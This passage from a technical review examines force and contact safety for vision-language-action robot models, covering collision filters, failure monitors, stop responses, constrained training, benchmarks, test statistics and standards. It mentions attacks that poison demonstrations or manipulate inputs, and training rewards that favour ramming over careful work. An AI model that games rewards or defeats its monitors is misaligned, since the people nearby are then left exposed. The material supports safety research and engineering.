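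The researchers also built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO. They took 16 manipulation tasks and placed everyday objects either close to the target or directly in the robot's path. With 50 random layouts for each of the 32 scenarios, this gave 1,600 episodes. They tested π0.5 with and without the filter, once with the hand only shifting position and once with it also rotating:

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
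|---|---|---|
| No collision, hand only shifts | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| No collision, hand also rotates | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, hand only shifts | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task completed, hand also rotates | 57.8% | 67.5% |

A collision did not end an episode. With full movement, π0.5 alone completed 57.8 percent of episodes but avoided collisions in only 17.1 percent, so in at least 40 percent it completed the task despite hitting something. The filter raised both figures, partly because the robot no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its way. On the longest tasks, however, the completion rate with full movement fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent when the filter was added.

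Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Collisions still occurred in 31 percent of the full-movement episodes. Sometimes the vision-language model chose the wrong object or the detector got the object's location wrong. The software also discards the farthest fifth of the measured points as probable errors, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The filter covers only the hand, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

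Newer filters address some of these gaps. *VLPSA* (2026) extends protection to the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several parts of the arm and accounts for moving obstacles.

Filtering can also make the model less reliable. When AEGIS lifts the hand over an obstacle, the hand may end up higher than in almost any of the training demonstrations, and the VLA may behave erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on more varied demonstrations, so that the model can continue the task after a filter has changed the robot's path.

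AEGIS has no force input and does not regulate contact that the task requires. To let a plug reach its socket, the filter must exempt the socket from the obstacles it avoids, and then nothing in the filter limits how hard the robot pushes the plug in.

### Wanted and unwanted contact

In contact-rich tasks, a filter has to allow the right contact and block the wrong contact. Sometimes too little force is also a failure. One test in *ForceWAM* required a robot to slide its tool along a line while pressing with 5 to 15 N. In wiping, according to *PhaForce* (2026), a hand that lifts slightly cleans nothing, while one that presses too hard increases the friction and starts to oscillate. A ceiling of 15 N would keep the robot from pressing too hard but not from pressing too lightly, so the model still has to produce most of the right behaviour itself.

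A force reading doesn't identify what the robot is pressing on. The filter needs information about the object, usually from cameras, to treat a finger differently from a plug. This makes the filter less independent of the VLA. If the VLA mistakes a finger for the edge of a lid, another vision model looking at the same image may well make the same mistake.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by setting different force limits for different places and stages of a task. For example, a robot might be limited to 30 N within 2 cm of the socket and 5 N everywhere else. This works when the task needs less force than a person can safely receive. For a 200 N press fit, the engineer has to keep hands out of the area, for example with a guard.

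### Detecting failure on real robots

Monitors instead check for signs that the robot is failing or is in an unfamiliar situation, then stop it or call a person. A monitor calculates a score during the task and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the two most important measures. The false-positive rate is the share of successful attempts in which the alarm goes off, and the detection time is how long the monitor takes to raise the alarm in failed attempts. Lowering the threshold catches failures sooner but causes more false alarms.

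*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two failure-detection scores that require no examples of failure. One measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The other compares successive action chunks where each new chunk overlaps the unexecuted end of the previous one. If the planned actions for the same moment keep changing, the model is probably failing. Computing both scores adds about a millisecond to the 77 milliseconds that π0.5 takes to produce a chunk.

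The researchers tested the monitor on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts at each. They scored how late the alarm came in failed attempts, from 0 (at the start) to 1 (no alarm before the end). With π0.5, the score ranged from 0.10 on a precise stacking task to 0.49 on a task with cups. In a one-minute attempt, a score of 0.49 means the alarm comes after about 29 seconds. A force can pass its limit in a few hundredths of a second, so a monitor like this can't replace a force limit.

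The monitor can also miss a robot that does the wrong thing consistently, such as ignoring an instruction. A robot that keeps pushing steadily on a fully inserted key might look just as consistent. Seligmann and colleagues say developers can't rely on the monitor alone when a robot is around people.

Other monitors are designed to warn before anything goes wrong. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts the result of a planned grasp just before the gripper closes, and cancels the grasp if failure looks likely. In 50 live attempts with each of four objects, it caught 88 percent of the bad grasps on a cup, all of them on a box, 86 percent on a pencil and 76 percent on a towel. It also cancelled 8 percent of the good grasps on the cup, 11 percent on the pencil and 25 percent on the box.

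In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing the problem of force. They recorded 2,852 attempts at 18 contact-rich tasks, with a force sensor at the wrist, and marked every moment when something was going wrong, such as jamming, slipping or pressing too hard. Their network predicts the images and forces over the next 50 steps, and a small second network uses these predictions to estimate whether something will go wrong.

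On tasks it had trained on, MAIA gave a continuous warning before 46 percent of the problems, typically 28 steps or 0.9 seconds ahead. On new tasks, after ten example recordings of each, it did so for 41 percent. A warning of 0.9 seconds is long enough for a robot to slow down or change its plan, but more than half of the problems came without a warning.

Force data raised MAIA's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on trouble and on normal operation, from 66.5 to 76.5 percent on familiar tasks. Even with force data, the monitor would misjudge nearly a quarter of normal moments if its error rates on trouble and on normal operation were equal.

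The network may be more useful for choosing actions than for raising alarms. Qiao and colleagues had π0.5 generate eight action chunks at a time, and the robot executed the one with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 real trials with each method, the success rate rose from 52.6 to 61.5 percent. Wiping improved most, from 46.7 to 66.7 percent, while insertion stayed at 63.3 percent.

### What a false alarm costs

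Operators may switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that detected every failure in its tests but raised false alarms in 13 percent of successful attempts. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared different responses in simulation by restarting the robot from many saved states. The paper assumed that an alarm ends the attempt and that resetting the scene takes time. Even with a detector that recognized every failure immediately, unnecessary resets took more time than the detector saved once false alarms interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts.

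Those figures measure time, not injuries, so a monitor with more false alarms may still be useful for safety. Preventing one broken finger may justify many resets. But the figures do show a conflict of interest, because an operator judged on output has a reason to raise the alarm threshold. It would help if responding to an alarm took less time. Cancelling a grasp before the gripper closes, as *ContactGuard* does, is much faster than clearing the table and starting again.

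The response also affects whether the robot can still succeed. In 14 of 66 failures with one of the models, there was a moment from which the robot had at least a 50% chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also pause, let go of the object if necessary and draw back. In other conditions, this short recovery move made things worse.

### Why stopping isn't always safe

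An industrial robot's emergency stop may be the wrong response to an alarm when a person's hand is caught between the robot and a table. If the controller holds the arm in place, the commanded position is still inside the hand, so the arm keeps pressing. If brakes lock the joints, the person can't push the arm away.

Letting the robot move freely after contact isn't a complete answer either. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compares reactions on a parallel robot, in which several legs move one platform. When the motors cancelled only gravity and otherwise let the robot move freely, collisions ended 40 milliseconds sooner than with an active retreat. But only the active movements fully released a clamped body part.

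To free a clamped person by actively retreating, the robot must first detect the clamping and then move in the right direction. *SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping experiments with another parallel robot, in which detecting and ending a clamping contact took up to 300 milliseconds. In one case, the release was incomplete, so the force dropped and then rose again, and a person might not have had time to pull free in between.

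When a robot is holding a load, letting go can be more dangerous than holding on. A robot that opens its gripper when it detects excessive force may drop a 20 kg box on someone's foot or spill a pot of hot soup. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall over. The safe response to a held load is usually to lower it slowly onto something solid, which requires the robot to keep working properly just after something has gone wrong.

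No single stopping response suits all these cases. For each stage of a task, the engineer has to decide whether the robot should hold, yield, retreat or lower its load, and test that response with a simulated hand in the way. The robot still needs this response even if a person can take over, because an operator may take a second or more to react, and an arm moving at 50 mm/s travels 5 cm in one second.

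### Does the model still matter?

If a separate layer limits the force whatever the model commands, the model's quality barely affects the risk of some harms. For example, if an arm physically can't press with more than 30 N, its broad, padded surface won't crush a hand, even if the model outputs random motions. That is a good reason to use light, weak arms wherever the task allows.

Most other limits are imperfect, so a better model still reduces the risk. Suppose a filter fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000. If the model issues 100 such commands a day, one gets through about every ten days, compared with about every three years if it issues one a day. Training the model to avoid danger, as SafeVLA does, can therefore add to a filter's protection.

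A poor model also makes it hard to keep strict force limits in place. When VLAs complete only 17 percent of their tasks under a 30 N limit, the company that owns the robot will want to raise the limit. A model that aligns a plug well needs less force to insert it, so the engineer can set the limit lower without losing output.

Even if the force-limiting layer works perfectly, it doesn't prevent harms such as cuts from a knife, burns from a soldering iron or the overheating of a half-inserted connector. A robot can also unplug a medical device or open a gas tap with a few newtons. No force limit would prevent that, because the force is normal for the task.

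## What does it mean to align a model that pushes and pulls?

An aligned robot does what its user wants, in the way the user wants, without using harmful means. A force limit covers only part of this. A robot may stay well within the forces allowed on a human hand and still shut a laptop hard enough to crack the screen, which achieves the right goal in the wrong way. It may also knock a glass off the desk to get to the laptop, which is a harmful means.

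### How many newtons is "gently"?

"Close the lid gently" doesn't specify a force, and the right force depends on the lid. A laptop lid might need 3 N. A snap-on lid for a food box might need 40 N to click shut, so a robot that stopped at 3 N would leave the box open. For the food box, "gently" probably means increasing the force slowly and stopping when the lid clicks.

Most objects have a range of acceptable forces. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with at least

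F_min = m·g/(2μ),

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.3, that is about 1 N for a 60-gram egg, 5 N for a paper cup of coffee weighing 300 grams, and less than 0.2 N for the same cup when empty. Suppose the cup buckles at 8 N when full but at 4 N when empty, because the coffee helps to support its sides. A grip of 6 N is then right for the full cup and crushes the empty one. With a plastic lid on, the two cups look the same, so the image and the instruction don't determine the right grip. The robot has to lift the cup slightly and feel for its weight or for slipping.

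People often give instructions that name an event instead of a number, as in "push until it clicks". This suits a robot with a force sensor, because a click usually appears in the readings as a sudden drop. But the model has to learn which pattern of readings the words refer to, and its training data rarely helps. *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard robot datasets label a recording "pick up the cup" and leave out directions such as "grasp tightly" or "make a gentle press".

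Software outside the model can enforce a rule that a user states, such as not to press on a painted surface. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend translating such rules into a force limit for a particular region and passing that limit to the safety layer. They warn that current models make mistakes in this translation, so the safety layer may enforce the wrong limit or protect the wrong surface.

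### Connecting touch with force

Before it learns any task, Huang and colleagues' own model, TaF-VLA, learns how images from a tactile sensor correspond to forces. To collect images paired with the true force, they built a machine with two mechanically linked platforms. One presses an object against a tactile sensor while the other presses an identical object against force sensors with the same motion. Using more than 60 objects and six tactile sensors, the machine recorded over 10 million pairs at about 100,000 an hour.

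An encoder then learned to match five successive tactile images, covering about a sixth of a second, with the forces recorded at the same time. The computer turns the tactile images into a list of numbers z and the forces into a code c, and training minimizes

L = −log [exp(s(z, c)/T) / Σ_k exp(s(z, c_k)/T)].

Here s measures how similar two lists are, T is a constant, and the sum runs over all the force codes in the training batch, including the matching one. The loss is small only if the tactile images match their own force code much better than they match the others. Two touches that look alike but involve different forces therefore get different representations.

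TaF-VLA adds this encoder to π0.5 and was trained on more than 10,000 demonstrations. A language model had rewritten the instructions to include phrases such as "apply light pressure". Its prompt prohibited numbers and described the task but included no force readings, so "gently" reflected a guess about the object rather than the force the operator had applied. If an operator squeezed a chocolate hard without breaking it, TaF-VLA would learn to treat that grip as gentle.

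Huang and colleagues tested each model on seven tasks, with 15 trials of each:

| Model | Touch input | Successes in 105 trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 39 |
| TaF-VLA, built on π0.5 | Encoder trained on forces | 68 |
| ACT, a smaller model | None | 28 |
| FreeTacMan, built on ACT | Tactile images | 45 |
| ACT with the new encoder | Encoder trained on forces | 50 |

Touch clearly helped. When the task was to slice a piece of jelly lying on a balloon without bursting the balloon, the success rate rose from 2 in 15 with π0.5 to 8 in 15 with TaF-VLA. The evidence that training on forces works better than using ordinary tactile images is weaker. TaF-VLA scored 64.8 percent and FreeTacMan 42.8 percent, but much of that gap may come from TaF-VLA's larger base model. When both methods used ACT, the difference was five successes in 105 trials, which could easily be chance.

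The experiments also don't show that TaF-VLA uses less force when the instruction says "gently". Huang and colleagues report success rates, not forces, and no trial compares the same task with "gently" and "firmly" in the instruction. Words about force are of little use to a model that can't sense it. Huang and colleagues report that plain π0.5 failed every time to pick up small weights with tweezers, even when they reworded the instruction.

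The encoder has a drawback for safety, because an engineer can't compare TaF-VLA's internal codes with a force limit in newtons. The team also tried a version that first converted touch into predicted forces, which can be compared with such a limit, but it did much worse with unfamiliar sensors, averaging 30 percent on one of them compared with 60 percent for TaF-VLA.

### How training can favour too much force

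A model trained by imitation copies the demonstrator's habits, including bad ones. The usual training objective, as Li and colleagues give it, contains no term for force, so a needlessly hard push counts as correct if the demonstrator made it. An operator who can't feel the contact may well push hard to be sure. If half the demonstrations use 10 N to close a box and half use 40 N, the model will tend to use each about half the time, even if 10 N was always enough.

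Keeping only successful attempts can make this worse. Suppose a robot makes equal numbers of soft and hard pushes, and 60 percent of the soft ones and 90 percent of the hard ones succeed. Hard pushes then make up 60 percent of the successes. If the developer trains the model on those, lets it practise and again keeps only its successes, the share of hard pushes rises to 69 percent. Even though nobody asked the robot to push harder, the share reaches 88 percent after five rounds.

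Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. A plug that slides in at 20 N and one that the robot rams in at 80 N earn the same reward. Rewards that favour speed can make ramming score higher. If a success loses 1 percent of its remaining value each second, ramming the plug in within 10 seconds with 92 percent reliability scores slightly higher on average (0.83) than inserting it carefully in 20 seconds with complete reliability (0.82).

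A broken egg counts as a failure, so training provides some signal against squeezing too hard, although the competing method RLT still broke eggs in the TORL-VLA trials. Worn connectors and bruised fruit are harder to learn from because the damage may appear only days later.

Penalizing force is not a complete solution either. A robot penalized for every newton it applies may learn to stop before the plug is fully seated, and it may still receive the reward if the developer uses a camera to judge success. The developer needs to reward a range of forces, and that range differs between objects.

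### Training with a limit on cost

Constrained training keeps the reward for finishing a task separate from the cost of doing it dangerously. The model learns to

maximize E[Σ r_t] while keeping E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

where r_t is the reward at each step, c_t is the safety cost, d is the budget and E means the average over many attempts. A common method is to maximize reward − λ × (cost − d). Training raises the weight λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under.

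Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to a VLA in simulated environments. They specified the safety requirements, provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour, and then trained the model to avoid it. On average, safety improved by 83.58 percent over the best earlier method and task performance by 3.85 percent. Neither figure measures contact force, so the results don't show that the robot learned to press more gently.

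A developer could train a robot to limit its force on average, but this still allows some dangerous pushes. Suppose the robot can insert a plug by forcing it, which works 95 percent of the time but exceeds 60 N in 40 percent of attempts. It can also feel for the hole, which works 85 percent of the time and exceeds 60 N in 5 percent of attempts. With no limit, the robot learns to force the plug. If the limit allows 10 percent of attempts to exceed 60 N, the robot succeeds most often by forcing the plug in one attempt out of seven and feeling for the hole in the rest.

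The choice of cost function also matters. If the cost is the average force above a 30 N limit, a policy that pushes with 500 N once in 1,000 attempts has about the same cost as one that exceeds the limit by half a newton every time, even though only the first would crush a hand.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on average cost leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. Its method estimates from images whether the robot can still avoid harm. While it can, training maximizes reward, but near the point where it no longer could, training concentrates on getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks of navigation and manipulation, the method reduced safety cost by 57 percent on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA.

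ShieldVLA's costs come from a vision-language model that scores visual input, and *SafeDojo* (2026) likewise predicts costs from generated video. Neither approach requires people to label every dangerous moment. Both suit visible dangers, such as a hand moving towards a vase, but cameras rarely show how hard a robot is pressing. Teaching a robot to press more gently would require costs that include force readings.

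Hu and colleagues add that safety training has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot is operating. Even a well-trained model therefore needs the external limits described earlier.

### When the robot improvises

GEN-1, the model that reached 99 percent success on several packing and folding tasks, sometimes solves problems in ways nobody taught it for the task. Generalist AI describes a robot sorting car parts that knocked a washer out of position in its grip. It could put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to adjust the grip, or use its other hand. In other cases the robot shook a bag to settle an object inside, or reached for something that was falling.

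In its April 2026 announcement, the company wrote that such behaviour can be a strength but "also at times a liability". It said success depends on the task and the user, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. It also said it wants better ways to steer its models towards what users want. The company didn't say in the announcement how often improvisation causes damage.

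Whether a recovery is welcome often depends on facts outside the task. Shaking a bag is fine if it holds toys but not if it holds eggs. Pushing a steel washer against a slot does little harm, but pushing a painted part the same way could scratch it. An object falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, so a robot hand that has to travel half a metre to catch it must average 1.1 m/s. That is more than eight times the permitted speed of 0.13 m/s calculated earlier for a typical industrial arm that could trap a person's hand.

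Forbidding all improvisation would make these models much less useful, since a robot that stops whenever a washer slips needs constant help. A developer could instead allow only recoveries that stay within the force and speed planned for the original task. The robot could then usually regrip the washer, but it could not lunge after a falling cup. It would drop more cups as a result, which is usually acceptable when people are nearby.

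### What the ASIMOV tests leave out

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test semantic safety, meaning whether a model chooses a harmless plan. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduced the original, built from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced a second version later that year. It tests, for example, whether a model recognizes that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee.

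The second version also tests whether models follow safety instructions for a particular robot body. According to *ARC* (2026), these instructions include force limits, and no model in the 2025 tests reasoned adequately about a specific body's constraints. A better score would show that a model considers a stated limit in its reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the arm stays below that limit.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the kind of system it is designed for, in which a reasoning model plans the task and hands each step to VLA. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that the benchmark tests:

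- refusing tasks that break operating rules
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks it probably can't do
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

These abilities could prevent some contact accidents. A reasoning model that recognizes a plug as too tight for its VLA can decline the job, and one that is unsure what "tighten it" means can ask. But all four concern deciding when the VLA should act. None measures how hard the arm presses while it acts, or whether it releases a trapped hand after a stop.

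The reasoning model is also too slow to regulate force itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest such model finds key moments in a video with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for moving on to the next step of a task, but a force can exceed its limit in far less time. Hansen and Xu also report that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

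*Gemini Robotics* (Google DeepMind, 2025) separates contact force from semantic safety and places it under physical action safety, alongside avoiding obstacles and keeping the robot stable. The division is sensible, but handling an object gently involves both kinds of safety. A semantic test can show that a model knows an egg is fragile, and a force test can show that the controller keeps to its limit, but neither shows that knowing the egg is fragile makes the robot grip it more softly.

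Checking the result afterwards can also miss how much force the robot used. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes that the reasoning model should verify after each step that the physical effect holds and that the user's intent is satisfied. If a robot slams a lid shut, the physical effect holds, but a picture of the closed lid doesn't show the slam. The robot would need a record of the force to judge whether it had closed the lid as the user wanted.

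### Knowing what is fragile or forbidden

Some engineers might regard alignment as secondary once a separate layer limits the force. They can test that limit without understanding the network, and it applies whatever the reason for a bad command, including a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues describe two broad kinds of attack: corrupting the demonstrations a model learns from, and manipulating the images and instructions it receives in use. Either could make a well-trained model misbehave, but a weak motor would still limit how hard the robot could push or pull.

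The opposing view is that only the model can identify what is fragile or forbidden. A 5 N push is harmless to a cardboard box but ruins wet paint. A force limit also can't stop the robot from opening the wrong drawer, which takes no more force than opening the right one. A single limit low enough to protect every fragile object would leave the robot unable to close a food box. In a factory with ten known parts, an engineer can set a limit for each, but nobody can do that for everything in a home.

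Models differ widely in how well they handle such hazards. *LEASH* (2026) tested six models that direct robots, using a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on real robots, and found harm rates from 9 to 77 percent. Even the lowest rate is too high to rely on the model alone.

The two views are compatible if the model can lower the force limit but never raise it. An engineer might set a limit of 50 N, and the model might lower it to 6 N for a full paper cup. If the model mistakes the cup for a mug and chooses 20 N, the cup collapses and coffee spills, but the grip can't crush a hand. The engineer's limit holds even if someone has tampered with the model. That fixed limit should therefore be the first protection against crushing injuries, but the model has to provide most of the protection against spilling coffee, scratching paint or opening the wrong drawer.

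This arrangement fails for jobs like the 200 N press fit, where a person's safety would depend on the robot telling a finger from a bearing. None of the alignment methods described here has been shown to do this reliably, so such jobs still need a guard.

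## What evidence of safety can be had, and what do the rules require?

It is much more difficult to show that a VLA won't use too much force than to check that a guard keeps hands away from a press, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. Dangerous failures are rare, and most published tests consist of a few dozen attempts, too few to rule them out.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the run is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

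(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row without a failure, which shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that it fails less than about once in 600 attempts. A robot that failed once in 600 attempts and packed 6,000 blocks a day would fail ten times a day.

Estimates from small trials with mixed results are even less certain. The Stanford model FACT inserted a power plug in 23 of 40 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 42 to 71 percent. Narrowing that range to five percentage points on either side of the estimate would take about 380 attempts.

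Engineers design protective systems, such as emergency stops, to much stricter targets. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these systems by performance level, from a to e. At level d, which is common for industrial robots, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

To show this by testing alone, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years of continuous running for one robot or about four months for a thousand. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. By comparison, GEN-1's run would have lasted five hours if each block took ten seconds.

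Engineers normally calculate the rate instead. They start from the known failure rates of parts, add a second channel that checks the first, and work out how often both would fail together. Suppose each of two force sensors fails once in 10,000 hours and the controller compares them every hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 2 percent of failures affect both sensors, such as when one crash damages both, they fail together about once in 500,000 hours, which is too often to meet the target.

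This method doesn't work when a neural network mistakes a finger for the edge of a lid, because no part has broken and a second copy of the network would make the same mistake. The practical answer is to keep the VLA out of the safety function and rely on a separate force limit that meets level d.

### Why success rates count the wrong event

Whether a robot completes its task doesn't show whether it acted safely. A robot that stops short of the socket has failed without hurting anyone, while a run that includes a near miss with a person can still count as a success. An injury happens only if the robot makes an unsafe movement, the protective layer fails to stop it, and a person is within reach.

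The 3/n formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble later use. Blocks packed in one session share the same lighting and camera calibration. If the camera slips out of place one day in 50, tests on a day when it stays in place reveal little about how the robot performs when it slips, however many blocks the robot packs.

For the same reason, the count is weaker evidence of safety when the object is new. FAVLA succeeded less often and pressed harder when it fitted a smaller gear than the one in its demonstrations.

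Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 50 hours at one attempt a minute. The developer would have to repeat these tests after every model update. Results from the previous version still give some reason for confidence, but a new version can be worse in contact, as π0.5 was on two of the Stanford tasks.

### What LIBERO-Safety measures

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, and testers can put a simulated person in the robot's way. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 75 simulated tasks of five kinds, at three levels of difficulty. Four kinds test how the robot moves, and the fifth tests whether a model refuses unsafe instructions.

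The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of the easier movement tasks. Each model then attempted every movement task ten times, and the researchers averaged the results over three separate training runs. Any breach of a safety rule ended the attempt and counted as a failure. π0.5 had the highest success rate overall:

| Task | π0.5, easiest level | π0.5, middle level | π0.5, hardest level | Best other model, hardest level |
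|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a suitable part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | 19.3% |
| Work with a simulated person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Avoid obstacles on the table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Avoid a hand holding an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

The hardest level uses situations left out of the demonstrations, such as objects at unfamiliar angles or hands in new poses. At every level, the older π0 succeeded in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts to get past a hand.

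On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 collided in 10 percent of attempts, and about four fifths of its failures involved no collision. Across the benchmark, robots often hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward posture or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87 percent of attempts at the same hand-avoidance tasks and never collided, so most of the scenes had a safe solution.

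Safety can also get worse while the success rate hardly changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell from 58.0 to 56.3 percent, but its collision rate rose from 2.7 to 6.3 percent. If each figure comes from 150 attempts, collisions rose from about four to nine, and chance could explain part of the increase.

In the refusal tests, two other models judged instructions from a picture of the scene. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 percent of openly harmful requests but 20 percent of those where the danger was hidden in the context. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56 percent of the openly harmful requests and 36 percent of those with hidden danger.

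In some tasks, the benchmark also limits force. The simulator calculates how hard each gripper finger presses on a delicate object and ends the attempt if either force passes a threshold. The published results cover success, collisions, time and smoothness but not peak force, so a grip just under the threshold scores the same as a gentle one.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. These gaps matter more when testing how hard a robot presses on a trapped hand, which depends on stiffness, friction and reaction time, than when testing whether it steers around a hand, which is mostly geometry. A good score in simulation is therefore better evidence that a robot avoids contact than that it controls contact well.

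### What a force test should record

Most VLA papers report success rates but not peak force. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues say that safety benchmarks in general have not kept up with what the models can do. Zhang and colleagues call for standard measures of force and of violations, and propose defining safety as a set of bounds on force over time, covering its size, how fast it rises and its impulse (force multiplied by duration).

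Peak force alone can't distinguish a knock from a squeeze. A steady 100 N lasting a hundredth of a second has an impulse of 1 newton-second, and the same force lasting a second has an impulse of 100. A useful test would record:

- the force throughout each contact, with several hundred readings a second
- the highest forces as well as the average, and how long each stayed above the limit
- the place and area of contact, including contact that a wrist sensor can't detect
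- the arm's speed, stiffness, tool and load
- the force that remains after a stop, and the time until the robot lets go

Future attempts can exceed the highest recorded force. If the peak in 40 attempts is 25 N, the 3/n rule shows only that fewer than about 7 percent of future attempts will exceed 25 N. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts with none above 25 N.

Testers learn more from each attempt if they create the dangerous situation on purpose. If a finger gets in the way once in 100,000 cycles, ordinary trials will almost never include it. If the tester instead puts a dummy finger there 300 times and the force limit works every time, that suggests the limit fails in less than about 1 percent of such cases. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one injury in ten million cycles, which would take 30 million ordinary cycles to show directly. The result depends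 on an accurate estimate of how often fingers get in the way and on a dummy that behaves like a real finger.

A tester can check the force limit without running the VLA, by sending the controller the worst commands available, such as a target far inside a wall, and measuring what the arm does. The results remain valid after a model update as long as the arm, tool and controller stay the same.

### Standards for fixed arms and for humanoids

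ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in part 1 and the complete installation in part 2. ISO revised both parts in 2025. Makers use performance levels to show that safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops are reliable enough. One example is the MR-1, an arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an outside certifier had approved its arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at performance level d. Such a certificate covers the arm's protective functions, not the whole installation.

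ISO 10218 doesn't fit humanoids well. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around.

ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction of travel a remote operator controls entirely. A second part will cover complete installations. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US trade body A3, said in February 2026 that publication was planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

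The standard for home robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026. ISO is also working on a standard for requirements common to service and industrial robots, which was only a working draft in June 2026.

### The European rules on machines that learn

Standards are voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training.

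Several of its requirements bear directly on robots that run a VLA:

- Errors in the control system must not create a hazardous situation.
- An autonomous machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- A lost network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
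- The maker must enable the machine to record the decisions of its safety software, and those records must last a year.

The requirement for a defined task fits VLAs poorly, because their main attraction is that they attempt whatever someone asks. A maker can comply by limiting the robot to a list of tasks and a fixed area, but that gives up much of the flexibility. If current technology can't fully meet one of the rules' objectives, the maker only has to get as close as possible.

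For most machines, the maker assesses its own product, but an outside body has to check safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned detector that lowers the force limit when it detects a person's hand is a safety function. A VLA that only determines where the robot's hand should go is not, because its purpose isn't to reduce a risk.

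The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), interprets the rule as covering any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. But a detector whose weights stay fixed after sale arguably doesn't evolve. On that narrower reading, a maker could use a frozen neural network to protect people without an outside check. A simple force limit with no learned parts isn't self-evolving on either reading.

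In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act to remove machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

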